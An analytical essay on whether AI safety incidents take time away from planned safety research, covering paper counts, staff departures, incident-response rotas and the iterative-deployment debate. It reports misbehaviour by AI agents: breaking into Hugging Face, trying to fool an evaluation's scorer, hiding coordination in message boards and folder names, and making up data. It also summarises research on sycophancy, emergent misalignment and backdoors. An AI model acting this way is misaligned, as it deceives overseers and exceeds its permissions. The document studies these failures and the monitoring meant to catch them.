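If incidents displaced a lot of research, we would expect labs to publish fewer safety papers. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) counted such papers in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI, published from January 2020 to March 2025 by five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. They searched the titles and abstracts for words such as "safety" and "alignment", then had a language model check the matches. This left 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, 383 of them from the companies. After adjusting for each institution's share of the authors, they found that such papers made up 16% of the companies' output and 12% of the universities'.

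Only 4% of the companies' papers dealt with areas that Strauss and colleagues considered high-risk, such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. About six papers covered behavioural problems such as sycophancy, and none covered addiction or the relationships people form with chatbots. But OpenAI and MIT had studied heavy chatbot use in autumn 2024, so a topic missing from the count may still have been studied.

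The data end a month before the GPT-4o rollback, so they can't show what research that incident or any later one displaced. They suggest that labs published little on sycophancy and emotional reliance before incidents made both subjects urgent.

A newer count, *Whose Safety?* (2026), covers 69,344 papers that ten major conferences accepted from 2020 to 2025, and measures the share about safety by year and venue. These shares are useful for following the whole field, but they can't reveal a slowdown at one lab. NeurIPS, the largest of the conferences, accepted 1,898 papers in 2020 and 5,286 in 2025, so a lab that published the same number there every year would have a shrinking share. The count also misses safety research that labs publish only on their own websites.

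Even with a complete count of papers, the effect of a typical incident would probably be undetectable, because each lab publishes so few. Adjusted for authorship, OpenAI published 64 papers on generative AI of all kinds in just over five years, or about 12 a year. In the earlier example of a 12-member team, one incident took up 5.8% of the team's year. A loss of that size would remove about 0.7 of a paper from OpenAI's annual total, but chance alone often moves a count of 12 up or down by three or four. Even a fall from 12 papers to 6 could be chance. An outsider would need roughly 2,000 papers from before the incidents and nearly as many from after them to distinguish a 6% fall from chance.

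### Announced goals and their results

Outsiders can sometimes learn more from a missed deadline than from a count, especially if they know why it was missed. Three dated plans show how much they can learn this way.

In 2023 OpenAI pledged to spend 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, on aligning superintelligence, or AI far more capable than people. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) mentions the pledge. OpenAI dissolved the team responsible, Superalignment, in May 2024, more than three years early, and reportedly never gave it the promised share. Because the pledge covered only computing power secured by 2023, the promised amount would be only 2% of the company's total if that total later grew tenfold. The GPT-4o rollback cannot explain the early end of this large safety research programme, because the rollback came almost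 a year later.

At xAI, the plan to demonstrate the results of Devin Kim's bias study in September 2025 became public only through Kim's lawsuit. Kim's dismissal, rather than incident work, disrupted that plan.

The third plan, OpenAI's Safety Fellowship, is still under way and ends in February 2027. It had been running for six days when the company began its September pause. If several fellows report late or reduced projects next year, the pause might be one reason, but only if their experiments needed those models.

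Other plans are too vague to check. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Shah said he expected another team at Google DeepMind to publish a paper on its persuasion tests, probably in 2026. He also said that an evaluation is good enough to guide decisions long before it is good enough to publish. If an incident delayed such a paper from spring to autumn, the lab would not have broken any promise, and outsiders would have no reason to notice.

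### What departing staff complained about

Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's Superalignment team with Ilya Sutskever, resigned in May 2024. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) quotes Leike as saying that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Leike had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities "for quite some time", and thought safety was losing out to products well before the incidents of 2025.

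More recent complaints are also about speed and priorities. Jacob Coxon, a former OpenAI researcher, left Anthropic in September 2026. According to NPR's *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (2026), he worried that AI was improving too fast for anyone to learn to control it in time. David Robinson, who left OpenAI soon afterwards, objected to the way it rushed from one launch to the next, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). The two people who said OpenAI had given Vallone an "impossible" mission come closest to blaming the workload from incidents, but they spoke anonymously.

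These statements are reasonable evidence that competition and product launches put pressure on safety work, since people from different teams and companies describe similar problems. They are weak evidence that incidents displace little research, because people who resign publicly tend to talk about their largest disagreement and may not mention losing three weeks to an investigation. Staff who remain may also be reluctant to criticise their employer.

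### Other causes that look the same from outside

Launch deadlines can reduce safety research even when there is no incident. In the transcript *Rohin Shah on AGI safety*, Shah says that companies keep the time between finishing a model and releasing it as short as possible. Staff have a strong incentive to make any test required before launch quick, even though they could probably make it better with more time.

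*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of research on staff who work on issues such as fairness and privacy, describes similar pressure. Product teams often set these staff's timelines and budgets, which can leave time only for superficial evaluations. Managers also often hire for product and model development first. The review covers responsible-AI staff across the industry, so it does not show that safety researchers at AI labs lost time to incidents.

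Commercial priorities can reduce all kinds of research, including safety research. *AI research takes a backseat to profits as Silicon Valley prioritizes products* (2025), a CNBC report republished by Newsio, describes how Meta, Google and OpenAI once gave researchers staff, computing power and considerable freedom. Experts in the report say the industry turned towards consumer products after ChatGPT's release in late 2022.

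A project can stop when its leader leaves and is hard to replace. Intelligibberish's *The Safety Teams Keep Disappearing* (2026) reports that Mrinank Sharma, who had led Anthropic's safeguards research since the team began and had studied sycophancy, resigned in early 2026, and that OpenAI disbanded its Mission Alignment team around the same time. If a researcher quits because of incident work, that work is part of the reason any research stops afterwards.

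Safety researchers may lack computing power even when they have time. Gan models a lab in which safety research, capability research and customers compete for the same chips. In the model's starting scenario, safety gets 5% of the total. If a surge in customer demand took one percentage point of the total from safety, safety research would lose a fifth of its computing power. The 5% is an assumption, but the competition is real. Gan quotes a filing in which Anthropic describes its computing power as "a single, fungible pool" and acknowledges that demand has historically exceeded capacity.

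Safety teams also spend time satisfying outsiders. On the podcast, Shah complained of requests that companies show their concern for safety in burdensome ways that do little to make AI safer. Wiblin suggested that much of this burden falls on the safety team, and Shah agreed. This work takes researchers away from planned studies just as an incident would. But critics want safety reports because they have few other ways to hold companies to account.

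These causes are hard to separate at Google DeepMind. Strauss and colleagues found that its public output on generative AI fell steeply between 2023 and 2024. They suggest that the company may be deliberately publishing less for competitive reasons, and that the drop probably also reflects its change from a pure research lab to one that develops Gemini. If secrecy is the cause, researchers may be doing as much research as before and keeping the results inside the company, but if the change to product work is the cause, they are doing less. Shah's account suggests that the safety team may be doing more safety work but producing filters and tests instead of papers. More incident work would also reduce the number of papers.

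OpenAI's publication record will be even harder to interpret. In 2026 it investigated the Hugging Face break-in, merged its safety and research teams, lost its head of safety systems, restricted work on its strongest models and dismissed two safety researchers. If it publishes fewer safety papers in 2027, any of these events could be the reason.

### A study that could settle the question

To separate the causes, a lab would need to record what its researchers do and why. Each researcher could log every half-day under a task and a reason. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* proposes a list of AI researchers' tasks, modelled on O\*NET, a US government database of occupations. According to Envisioning's *O\*NET for AI R&D*, the list has more than 60 tasks in six categories: decide, design, build, run, analyze and communicate.

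The list would make records from different teams comparable, but the reason for the work matters just as much. A researcher who analyses a model's flattering answers may be doing a planned study, preparing for a launch or investigating an incident. The log would therefore have to offer all three as reasons, along with requests from outsiders. The lab would also have to start logging well before an incident, because people remember their working hours poorly and may blame a dramatic event for delays that had already begun.

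Counting hours alone can mislead. Shah warned that judging companies by their effort encourages them to advertise "1,000 hours" of safety work that had no effect on any decision. So the study would also need milestones that each team sets in advance, such as a finished dataset, a first result and an internal draft. Internal drafts would count even if the company never published them, which would deal with the problem of secrecy. Researchers could also keep a short list of the informal ideas they dropped.

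With logs of staff time, waiting times for computing power and milestones, the different causes should leave different patterns.

| Main cause | What the records should show |
|---|---|
| Incidents | Delays that begin with an incident, mostly for people who worked on it |
| Launch deadlines | Delays before launches, even in quiet months |
| Commercial priorities | A lasting fall in the hours for planned research |
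| Departures | Delays mainly in projects that lost members |
| Lack of computing power | Experiments that are ready to run but have to wait |
| Secrecy | Projects that finish on time but never become public |

The next step would be to compare teams that are on call for incidents with teams that are not. Suppose the average delay to a milestone rises from two weeks before an incident to six weeks after it for the on-call teams, and from two weeks to three for the others. The estimated effect of being on call is then

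(6 − 2) − (3 − 2) = 3 weeks.

The calculation subtracts the one-week increase that both groups share, because something else, such as a shortage of chips, may have caused it. But teams that are not on call may have to wait for colleagues or shared services that are busy with the incident. If so, the incident caused part of the shared week too, and three weeks is an underestimate. On-call teams may also work more closely with products, in which case a launch at the same time would delay them more than the other teams and make the estimate too high.

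A rota would allow a fairer comparison. If researchers take turns on call and nobody can predict when a model will fail, luck largely determines who has to deal with an incident. The study could compare those who were on call during an incident with teammates whose turns were quiet. The comparison would no longer be fair if managers departed from the rota, for example by always calling in the person who knew the model best.

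The study would still need about 28 projects in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a three-week effect, if delays typically vary by about four weeks around their average. A 12-member team with three people on each four-month project completes about 12 projects a year, so one such team would need almost five years. Five teams could finish in about one year if incidents affected half of their projects.

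Few labs would want to publish such detailed records about their staff. Strauss and colleagues propose giving approved academics limited samples of data on how people use AI systems, and giving accredited auditors fuller access if they sign confidentiality agreements. A similar arrangement could work here, with the auditor publishing only combined results from several labs. But confidentiality agreements might not protect the records in court, so a lab facing lawsuits over its incidents may not want to log every safety project it postponed.

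## What incidents give back to safety research

Some reactive work is also research. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in concluded that the agents were mainly trying to fool the evaluation's scorer. That conclusion explains one failure, and it is also a finding about how AI agents behave. A log of working hours would record the time researchers lose to an incident but not what they learn from it. How much an incident adds to safety research depends on whether researchers would have done the same work without it and, if so, how much later.

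### What an incident provides

Researchers who study misbehaviour often have to train a model to act badly first. Incidents let them study misbehaviour that nobody intended. No lab could responsibly let its agents attack another company as an experiment, but after the break-in researchers had the logs of a real attack. OpenAI also built a new evaluation from the tasks that had led to much of the cheating.

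These records are expensive to use. By early October 2026, OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day to review 50 petabytes of data for unintended agent activity, according to a summary in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). OpenAI is looking for further incidents, so any benefit to research is a by-product. The cost also doesn't show how many safety researchers take part.

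An incident also changes what managers will approve. OpenAI was already working on sycophancy evaluations before April 2025 and sped up that work after the rollback. Its researchers had suggested reminders to take a break, but the idea lapsed until users were seriously harmed. In both cases the incident mainly helped get an existing idea adopted rather than teaching researchers something new, though this can still prevent a great deal of harm.

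### A sycophancy benchmark published weeks after the rollback

*Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, May 2025) introduced ELEPHANT, a test of how far models go to protect a user's self-image. It cites the GPT-4o rollback as a warning that sycophancy may go unnoticed until after release.

Earlier tests, including Anthropic's from 2022, check whether a model changes its answer to match a belief the user has stated. A tester might ask which country grew the most rice in 2020 and add "I think it's India". These tests work only if there is a known answer to compare the model's answer with. People who want personal advice rarely state a belief that anyone can check. Someone who asks how to approach a difficult colleague has assumed that the colleague is difficult, and a sycophantic model accepts that assumption without questioning it.

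Cheng and colleagues based their test on the sociologist Erving Goffman's concept of "face", the positive self-image people try to maintain when dealing with others. They collected 3,027 requests for personal advice, along with answers written by people, and gave the requests to eight models. GPT-4o graded the answers. Three human annotators checked 750 of its labels, and their majority label matched GPT-4o's more than 83% of the time on every measure.

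| Behaviour | Models' answers | People's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Reassures the user without criticism | 76% | 22% |
| Hedges instead of advising directly | 87% | 20% |
| Suggests coping or reflection, but nothing that would change the situation | 53% | 17% |
| Accepts the assumptions in the question | 90% | 60% |

The models also judged 4,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The forum had found half of the posters at fault, and on average the models approved of the behaviour in 42% of those cases. One poster had hung bags of rubbish on a tree because the park had no bins, and GPT-4o praised the poster's intention to clean up. The gap between models and people is large on every measure, though Reddit's verdicts are an imperfect standard because strangers may be harsher than friends.

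Two of the results would have been useful to OpenAI in April 2025. The first is that older tests do not predict social sycophancy. Gemini 1.5 Flash was the least socially sycophantic of the eight models, but another study, which tested whether models agree with users' stated beliefs, had ranked it the most sycophantic. A lab that ran only a test like Anthropic's could have passed a model that flatters people who ask for advice.

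Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic had suggested that models become sycophantic because developers train them on human preferences. Cheng and colleagues examined 1,404 requests for advice in three public preference datasets. The preferred answers were more reassuring and more hedged than the rejected ones, but no more likely to accept the user's assumptions. This supports OpenAI's view that a reward based on users' ratings can encourage flattery.

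The study had most likely begun before the incident. At most about a month passed between the rollback and the paper, which is very little time to assemble the datasets, test eight models, label hundreds of answers by hand and try several remedies. The rollback gave the researchers a striking example and probably more readers. They work at universities (Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and Oxford), so the study took no time from any lab's safety researchers.

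ELEPHANT was still in use 18 months later. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) applies it to every checkpoint (a version of a model saved during training) that the developers of three model families have released. Researchers can use the results to find the stage at which sycophancy appears, and the title suggests that preference training is not the main cause. That would complicate the explanation Sharma's team proposed. Comparing checkpoints is difficult because models that have only been through pre-training often write broken text, so the paper also reports results for coherent, relevant answers alone. Outsiders cannot do the same for GPT-4o because OpenAI has not released its checkpoints.

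*Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) compares a model's answers in its chat window with its answers through the API, which programmers use. Part of the test uses 1,000 pairs of posts in which each side of a conflict asks for a verdict, which reveals whether the model agrees with whoever is asking. Because sycophancy differs between the two access modes, a lab that tests through the API may get scores that do not reflect what ordinary users see.

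### OpenAI's research on emergent misalignment

OpenAI published another study in June 2025, about two months after the rollback, and its origins had even less to do with any incident. Earlier that year, Betley and colleagues had trained GPT-4o to write insecure code and found that it also began to give malicious answers to unrelated questions, which they called "emergent misalignment". Their training data, 6,000 coding requests with flawed answers, came from Anthropic's planned "sleeper agents" study, which had a different subject.

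In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues asked when emergent misalignment happens, why, and how to reverse it. They trained copies of GPT-4o on wrong answers in health, law, car maintenance and other fields, with about 6,000 questions in each. They gave the models 44 prompts designed to bring out bad behaviour. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. Models trained on correct answers did not become misaligned.

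To find the cause, the researchers compared the model's internal activity before and after the training, using a sparse autoencoder that split this activity into 2.1 million features.

1. Run both versions on the same prompts and measure how active each feature is on average.
2. Rank the features by how much their activity increased, and keep the top 1,000.
3. Strengthen each feature in the original model and weaken it in the misaligned one, to see whether the bad behaviour appears and disappears.
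4. Read the texts that activate the remaining features most strongly, to learn what they represent.

Ten features passed the third step. The most powerful one responds to quotations from morally dubious characters, and the researchers named it the "toxic persona". They think the model learns many such characters from its pre-training text, and that training on bad answers strengthens one of them because this makes the bad answers more likely. Strengthening the character would also bring out its other habits.

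This could help labs catch faults before release. The toxic persona became more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, while the ordinary test found no misalignment until 25% of the health examples or 75% of the code examples were bad. The repair needed fewer than 200 correct examples to reduce misalignment to 0.5% or less, even when the examples came from a different field.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they had an easy case. They already knew what the fault was, could reproduce it at will, and compared versions separated by only a short period of training. An investigator of the GPT-4o update would also have known the fault and been able to reproduce it, but would not have had versions so close together, because the update combined many changes. There is no public account of whether OpenAI tried the method on that update.

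The paper's introduction mentions sycophancy as a fault of deployed models and cites a 2025 OpenAI publication, probably about the GPT-4o update. But the experiments follow from Betley's discovery, so the incident was at most an illustration. Johannes Heidecke, a co-author, was telling colleagues that same month about his team's plans to protect vulnerable users. So OpenAI published at least one major planned study during a busy period of reactive work, although the researchers may have finished most of the experiments before the rollback.

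The study also found a dangerous fault without any user being harmed. OpenAI keeps a version of GPT-4o with no safety training for internal evaluations, and this version sometimes recommended suicide unprompted. Further training on harmless human-written text made the fault worse. Two months later, the Raine family sued OpenAI over the released product.

University researchers Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues later continued this line of work in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), which found similar features in four open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download). Strengthening a single feature could make an aligned model misbehave in up to 62% of cases. The researchers then searched a million web documents for the origin of these features and kept finding stories about villains and domination. From the sleeper agents study onwards, researchers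 chose the question behind each step, and none of the steps needed a post-launch incident.

### What planned research had already provided

By April 2025, researchers had been able to define and measure sycophancy for three years, thanks to Anthropic's tests, and Sharma's work had pointed to human preferences as a likely cause. This earlier work probably helps explain how OpenAI could publish a plausible diagnosis within eight days.

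The company's study with MIT helped in a similar way with the work on emotional reliance. Participants in its month-long trial were not selected for having had a problem, so the researchers could compare heavy users with light ones, which complaint records do not allow. The heaviest users had worse outcomes. This does not prove that heavy use harms people, since lonely people may also talk to a chatbot more, but it helped OpenAI decide what to investigate.

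The trial was much too small to study emergencies. At OpenAI's estimated rate of 0.07% a week, a group of 981 people would include an average of 0.7 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania, and there is about an even chance it would include none. To learn how ChatGPT treats such users, the company needed conversations from its full user base and clinicians to judge them. The resulting taxonomies and tests are the best example of research prompted by an incident, because OpenAI did not make this work a priority until people had been harmed.

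Most of the concepts and methods in these cases came from planned research, while the incidents provided rare examples and motivated labs to act. A lab that repeatedly postpones planned research to deal with incidents will therefore learn less from each incident, because its investigators will have fewer tools ready. Labs could also have gained some of the benefit without the harm by adopting these methods earlier; OpenAI, for example, could have run a sycophancy test in 2024.

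### The dispute over iterative deployment

OpenAI treats learning from released models as a safety method, which it calls "iterative deployment". It releases a system, watches how people use it and fixes what goes wrong. The company explained its reasoning in a March 2025 blog post, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*. OpenAI used to expect AGI to arrive as a sudden jump. On that view, a lab can only practise for that moment, and it will treat today's systems with more caution than their apparent power warrants. The company gave the example of GPT-2, an early language model it held back because of concerns about malicious use. It now sees the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, so the way to make the next one safe is to "learn from the current system".

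The argument has merit, because no test programme can anticipate everything that hundreds of millions of people will do with a model. But it holds only if the next system resembles the current one closely enough for the lessons to carry over, and if the failures along the way are small enough to recover from.

Soon after the post appeared, Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, accused the company of rewriting its history and argued that the post favoured releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). About seven weeks later, OpenAI made the kind of decision he was worried about. It released the flattering GPT-4o update because its measurements looked good, although experienced testers felt that something was off.

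The most detailed criticism from a recent insider is David Robinson's essay "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken", published in The Atlantic on 3 October 2026. Robinson worked at OpenAI for three and a half years. He helped draft its Preparedness Framework, the rules it uses to judge dangerous capabilities, and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026).

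Robinson conceded that OpenAI had "thrived by trial and error", but wrote that this approach "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", and that "the scale of those failures is growing as systems get more capable". His main example was the Hugging Face break-in. He wanted AI companies to operate like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection and slow, careful planning, so that one person's mistake could not lead to disaster. He had never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience of keeping aircraft or reactors safe, and wrote that "AI companies don't know how – but other people do", as quoted in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026).

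OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company makes sure its models do not become more capable than it can safely manage, and that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". He also listed improvements to security, training, outside evaluation and monitoring. Constantin's reporting supports the claim about holding back models. In the same week, OpenAI shelved a planned launch of its Astra model after it failed the company's own safety tests. But Pusateri did not address Robinson's central point, and most of the improvements he listed dealt with weaknesses that the summer's incidents had exposed. OpenAI was again repairing its safeguards after a failure, as Robinson had described.

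The two sides could settle much of their disagreement if they knew whether labs learn to prevent failures faster than the harm from each failure grows. If each new generation of models has half as many failures as the last, because the lab learns from its mistakes, but each failure does three times as much harm, then total harm rises by 50 percent with each generation.

| Generation | Failures | Harm per failure | Total harm |
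|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 1 | 8 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| 3 | 2 | 9 | 18 |
| 4 | 1 | 27 | 27 |

In this example, total harm more than triples even though the lab steadily improves. If the harm per failure grew by a factor of only 1.5 each generation, the total would fall from 8 to about 3.4. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. Even a falling total would be little comfort if a later failure were irreversible, because nobody could use its lessons.

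OpenAI's record partly supports each side. The company learned well from the sycophancy incident, since GPT-5 was much less sycophantic than GPT-4o, but less well from the July break-in, because another model got limited internet access two months later. The failures went from a flattering chatbot to agents that break into other companies' systems, which fits Robinson's claim that they are getting bigger, though a few cases cannot establish a trend.

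The break-in in his main example happened during internal testing, so a ban on early releases would not have stopped it. The example better supports his broader complaint about trial and error inside the company. Airlines also learn a great deal from investigating accidents, so his comparison leaves room for learning from failure, though it suggests preparing much more carefully first.

According to Bot Mutiny, Robinson also wrote that he had not stayed to push for change because the constant rush had left him and his colleagues little time to think about major changes, let alone carry them out. He was describing the rush from one launch to the next, and he worked on transparency (Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026)), so this is not evidence that incidents divert safety researchers. But such a rush is a serious problem for iterative deployment,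 which only works if people have time to act on what they learn from failures.

### Research on the failures that users notice

If incidents help set the research agenda, researchers may concentrate on faults that users complain about and miss others. For example, when Cheng and colleagues tried to make models less sycophantic, they found it fairly easy to reduce reassurance and hedging, which are matters of wording. It was harder to stop models from approving of bad behaviour or accepting false assumptions. When told to question the user's assumptions, GPT-4o often did so only superficially. A lab that works through its complaints could therefore remove the compliments and leave a model that still agrees with people when it shouldn't.

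A model that deceives people successfully will produce few or no complaints, so research on such models has to begin without an incident, as the sleeper agents study did.

On the other hand, labs had published very little about sycophancy before the rollback, according to Strauss and colleagues' count of papers, so the attention that followed may have filled a gap more than it distorted the field. To find out whether it has since gone too far, someone would have to repeat the count for the period after April 2025 and compare growth in papers on sycophancy and emotional reliance with growth in papers on deception.

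## Who handles incidents: shared staff, rotations and separate teams

How much research an incident displaces depends partly on who handles it. A lab can call whoever knows the model best, put researchers on a rotation, run a separate response team, keep some staff time free for incidents, or cap the time anyone spends on them. Labs can also combine these arrangements, as OpenAI does.

### Calling whoever knows the model

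When a lab has no plan for handling incidents, managers call the people who built or studied the model. Those people can usually rule out wrong explanations fastest. This arrangement takes no staff time between incidents, and it doesn't interrupt anyone else's research.

The same few people are called for every incident. Suppose a team has six incidents a year, and each takes one person two weeks, plus another week to get back into their research. If managers always call the same expert, the expert loses 18 of 46 working weeks. If six people handle one incident each, each loses about three weeks, though some will need longer than the expert would have.

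The arrangement also fails when the expert leaves. Around the time OpenAI was still reviewing older logs for further cases, it dismissed two researchers who had worked on the Hugging Face investigation.

### Google's cap and the size of a rota

Google's site reliability engineers keep the company's services running and write software that makes those services more reliable. Urgent work can crowd out these software projects, much as incidents can crowd out planned research. *Site Reliability Engineering* (Beyer, Jones, Petoff and Murphy, 2016) describes Google's rule that operational work, such as alerts, tickets and manual maintenance, should take less than 50% of each engineer's time. A team that exceeds this cap can hand the excess back to the product's developers, who get the extra tickets and may have to join the on-call rota. This gives the developers a reason to write software that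 fails less often.

In Google's surveys, engineers reported spending about 33% of their time on such work on average, but some reported none and others 80%. A team can therefore meet the target while one member spends most of their time on this work.

Google also limits time on call to 25%. Each shift needs a main responder and a backup, so in a team of n people who take week-long shifts, each person is on duty for 2/n of the weeks.

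| People on the rota | Share of weeks each is on duty |
|---|---|
| 3 | 67% |
| 6 | 33% |
| 8 | 25% |
| 12 | 17% |

A team needs at least eight people to run a rota within Google's limit. xAI's safety team of two or three could not have run one and still done much research. In a larger team, people off duty can count on an uninterrupted week, and those on duty can schedule work that tolerates interruptions.

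Google's numbers don't transfer directly to AI labs. An on-call incident at Google takes about six hours on average, including the diagnosis, repair and postmortem, whereas OpenAI published its technical report on the Hugging Face break-in 38 days after the alert. A 50% cap would also be very loose for researchers. In the earlier example of a 12-member team, one incident took 25 person-weeks, so the team could have 11 such incidents a year before reaching the cap.

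A lab would therefore need a lower cap, and someone to take the incident work above it. No AI lab is known to have set such a cap for its safety researchers. The teams that train the models are the closest equivalent to Google's developers, but they need a reason to help. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI proposes requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, and its guidelines cover investigations of misalignment incidents. If an unfinished investigation could delay a training run, the people who wanted the run would have a good reason to lend staff.

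### Why a new kind of model failure is hard to hand over

A rotation works only if the person on duty can deal with the problem. For a server fault, that person usually has an error message, written instructions for common failures and a clear test of success, which is whether the server works again. They may have none of these for a new kind of model failure.

OpenAI's on-call staff had this difficulty in June 2026, when they let the cybersecurity evaluation continue. Such a test would normally involve some probing of the network, and the agents' message board didn't look like a fault. The agents had set it up with login details that OpenAI had given them for another purpose.

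Engineers rebuilt the shared service in early July, but a day after the evaluations resumed, the research model's agents were passing notes again, in folder names instead of files. The rebuild had closed one channel, but the model had probably learned during training to look for others. According to OpenAI, agents had a message board and internet access while the model was being trained.

An engineer can confirm within minutes that a server is running, but few people on a general rota would know enough about what a model's training rewarded to find out whether it has learned an unwanted behavior.

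### Separate response teams and OpenAI's new protocol

A separate response team protects research better than a rotation because its members have no planned studies to interrupt, and they get better at handling incidents with practice. OpenAI already had such teams before the break-in. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, describes an AI Safety Incident Response Plan, under which response teams investigate the cause and extent of an incident and contain the damage. The company has a separate plan for cybersecurity incidents.

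With two plans, someone has to decide what kind of incident has happened, and that decision can determine who responds. OpenAI handled the Hugging Face break-in as a security incident but treated another case of misalignment as a research finding, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. Reuters reported that OpenAI's leaders had known about that case for weeks and kept it hidden while they dealt with the aftermath of the break-in. A spokesperson said the legal team had not discouraged an investigation.

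In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it would centralise its incident response and add a protocol for misalignment to its safety plan. The protocol will set triggers for escalation, such as an attempt to bypass a security boundary or unauthorised coordination between agents. It will also specify which teams must take part and who can pause a run, isolate a system or approve a restart.

The triggers are probably the most useful part, because they let an on-call engineer act on a sign that only a researcher would fully understand. A trigger for unauthorised coordination should have caught the message board in May. But the next unfamiliar behaviour may not match a trigger, so OpenAI still needs specialists who can recognise it.

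OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors finding something worrying, and the most severe alerts page staff at any hour. The safety, security and research teams should then pause the run unless they can rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes. This means researchers don't have to find the cause in the middle of the night before they act, but a false alarm can stop a legitimate experiment. OpenAI is also working on a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody answers the page.

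OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published on 16 September, gave its safety and alignment teams another regular duty. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that any employee can flag a suspected case, which these teams then review. OpenAI aims to disclose simple cases within six business days and cases that need a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases take longer. One of the first six reports described a model that searched GitHub for leaked access keys and then made up earnings data it could not find.

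The alignment team is clearly closely involved, and Kai Chen, one of its research leads, explained the process to Axios. This is good evidence that safety researchers at OpenAI have recurring incident work. It does not show how many hours they spend on it or what they postpone, though a six-day deadline leaves them little freedom to schedule it around their research.

### How Anthropic and Google DeepMind divide the work

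Anthropic and Google DeepMind protect alignment research by dividing subjects between teams. At Anthropic, the Safeguards organisation handles misuse and has an on-call rota. The Alignment Science team, led by Jan Leike, studies longer-term questions, such as how people can supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

Google DeepMind's AGI safety and alignment team works on the more serious harm that advanced AI might cause and doesn't patch current products, according to *三大巨头接连翻车，大模型的安全防线怎么总绷不住？* (苗, 2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu. Another team in the same department, Gemini Safety, handles safety training for current Gemini models.

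This division works well when someone finds a new jailbreak or a customer breaks the rules, but less well when a model does something harmful that nobody asked for, because explaining such behaviour is alignment research. Explaining the break-ins by Anthropic's Claude models, for example, very likely required the company's researchers.

The boundary is also less strict in practice. Rohin Shah's team at Google DeepMind, for example, has been shifting from research papers to implementation. At Anthropic, Andrea Vallone's job on the Alignment Science team includes shaping how Claude behaves in new situations, which is close to product work. Neither company is known to have published how often its alignment researchers help with incidents.

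### Keeping some capacity in reserve

A lab can also leave some staff time unassigned, as Repenning and colleagues recommended after studying product development. If the 12-member team plans only 90% of its time, it has 55 person-weeks a year left, enough for two incidents of 25 person-weeks each.

A reserve alone isn't enough, because incident work comes in bursts. A 10% reserve provides 1.2 people at any one time, but the incident in the example needs the equivalent of six people for its first three weeks. So the team also needs projects it can pause for three weeks without losing much, such as improvements to its tools. Managers also have to protect the reserve, because it looks like waste between incidents and there is always a promising study that could use the time.

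No lab has described such a reserve for its safety researchers. When OpenAI and Anthropic needed many more people for security and safety work in 2026, they took them mainly from product engineering and model training, so those much larger groups served as the reserve. This takes some of the work off safety researchers. However, a product engineer can learn to build a secure test environment much sooner than they can learn to explain why a model cheats, so the hardest questions still go to the same few researchers.

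### OpenAI puts safety under research

In July 2026 OpenAI also put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, previously the head of alignment, who became vice president of research and safety. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, explained the change in a memo seen by Maxwell Zeff of WIRED. He wrote that OpenAI was training models much faster and releasing them more often, which created "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before". According to The Next Web, this was the second time in less than two years that the company had placed its safety organisation under a research leader.

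Zeff's article appeared on 10 July, nine days before the alert that exposed the Hugging Face break-in, so the reorganisation was not a response to the break-in. It could still affect how the next incident is handled. Someone in charge of both groups can move people from model training to an investigation without negotiating with another department, but can just as easily take safety researchers off a long-term study to deal with something urgent. Critics warned that the safety teams would have less power to delay a product. The teams may also find it harder to insist that something strange in a colleague's training run is an incident.

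The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. OpenAI denies this, but the Financial Times did not withdraw its report. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, quotes the company as saying that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety.

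Different senior staff in existing teams are now responsible for different risks. Nobody disputes this, and the disagreement is mostly about whether the arrangement still counts as a team. Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* noted that OpenAI had a head of preparedness in early July.

Dividing the work by subject could cause trouble when an incident involves several subjects. The Hugging Face break-in combined a cyberattack, cooperation between agents and an attempt to fool a scorer. Specialists in each area might recognise their own part, but someone has to put the parts together, and nobody did so in time that July. Jain, to whom all the specialists report, could take on that role. The new incident protocol should also help if it brings the specialists together early enough.

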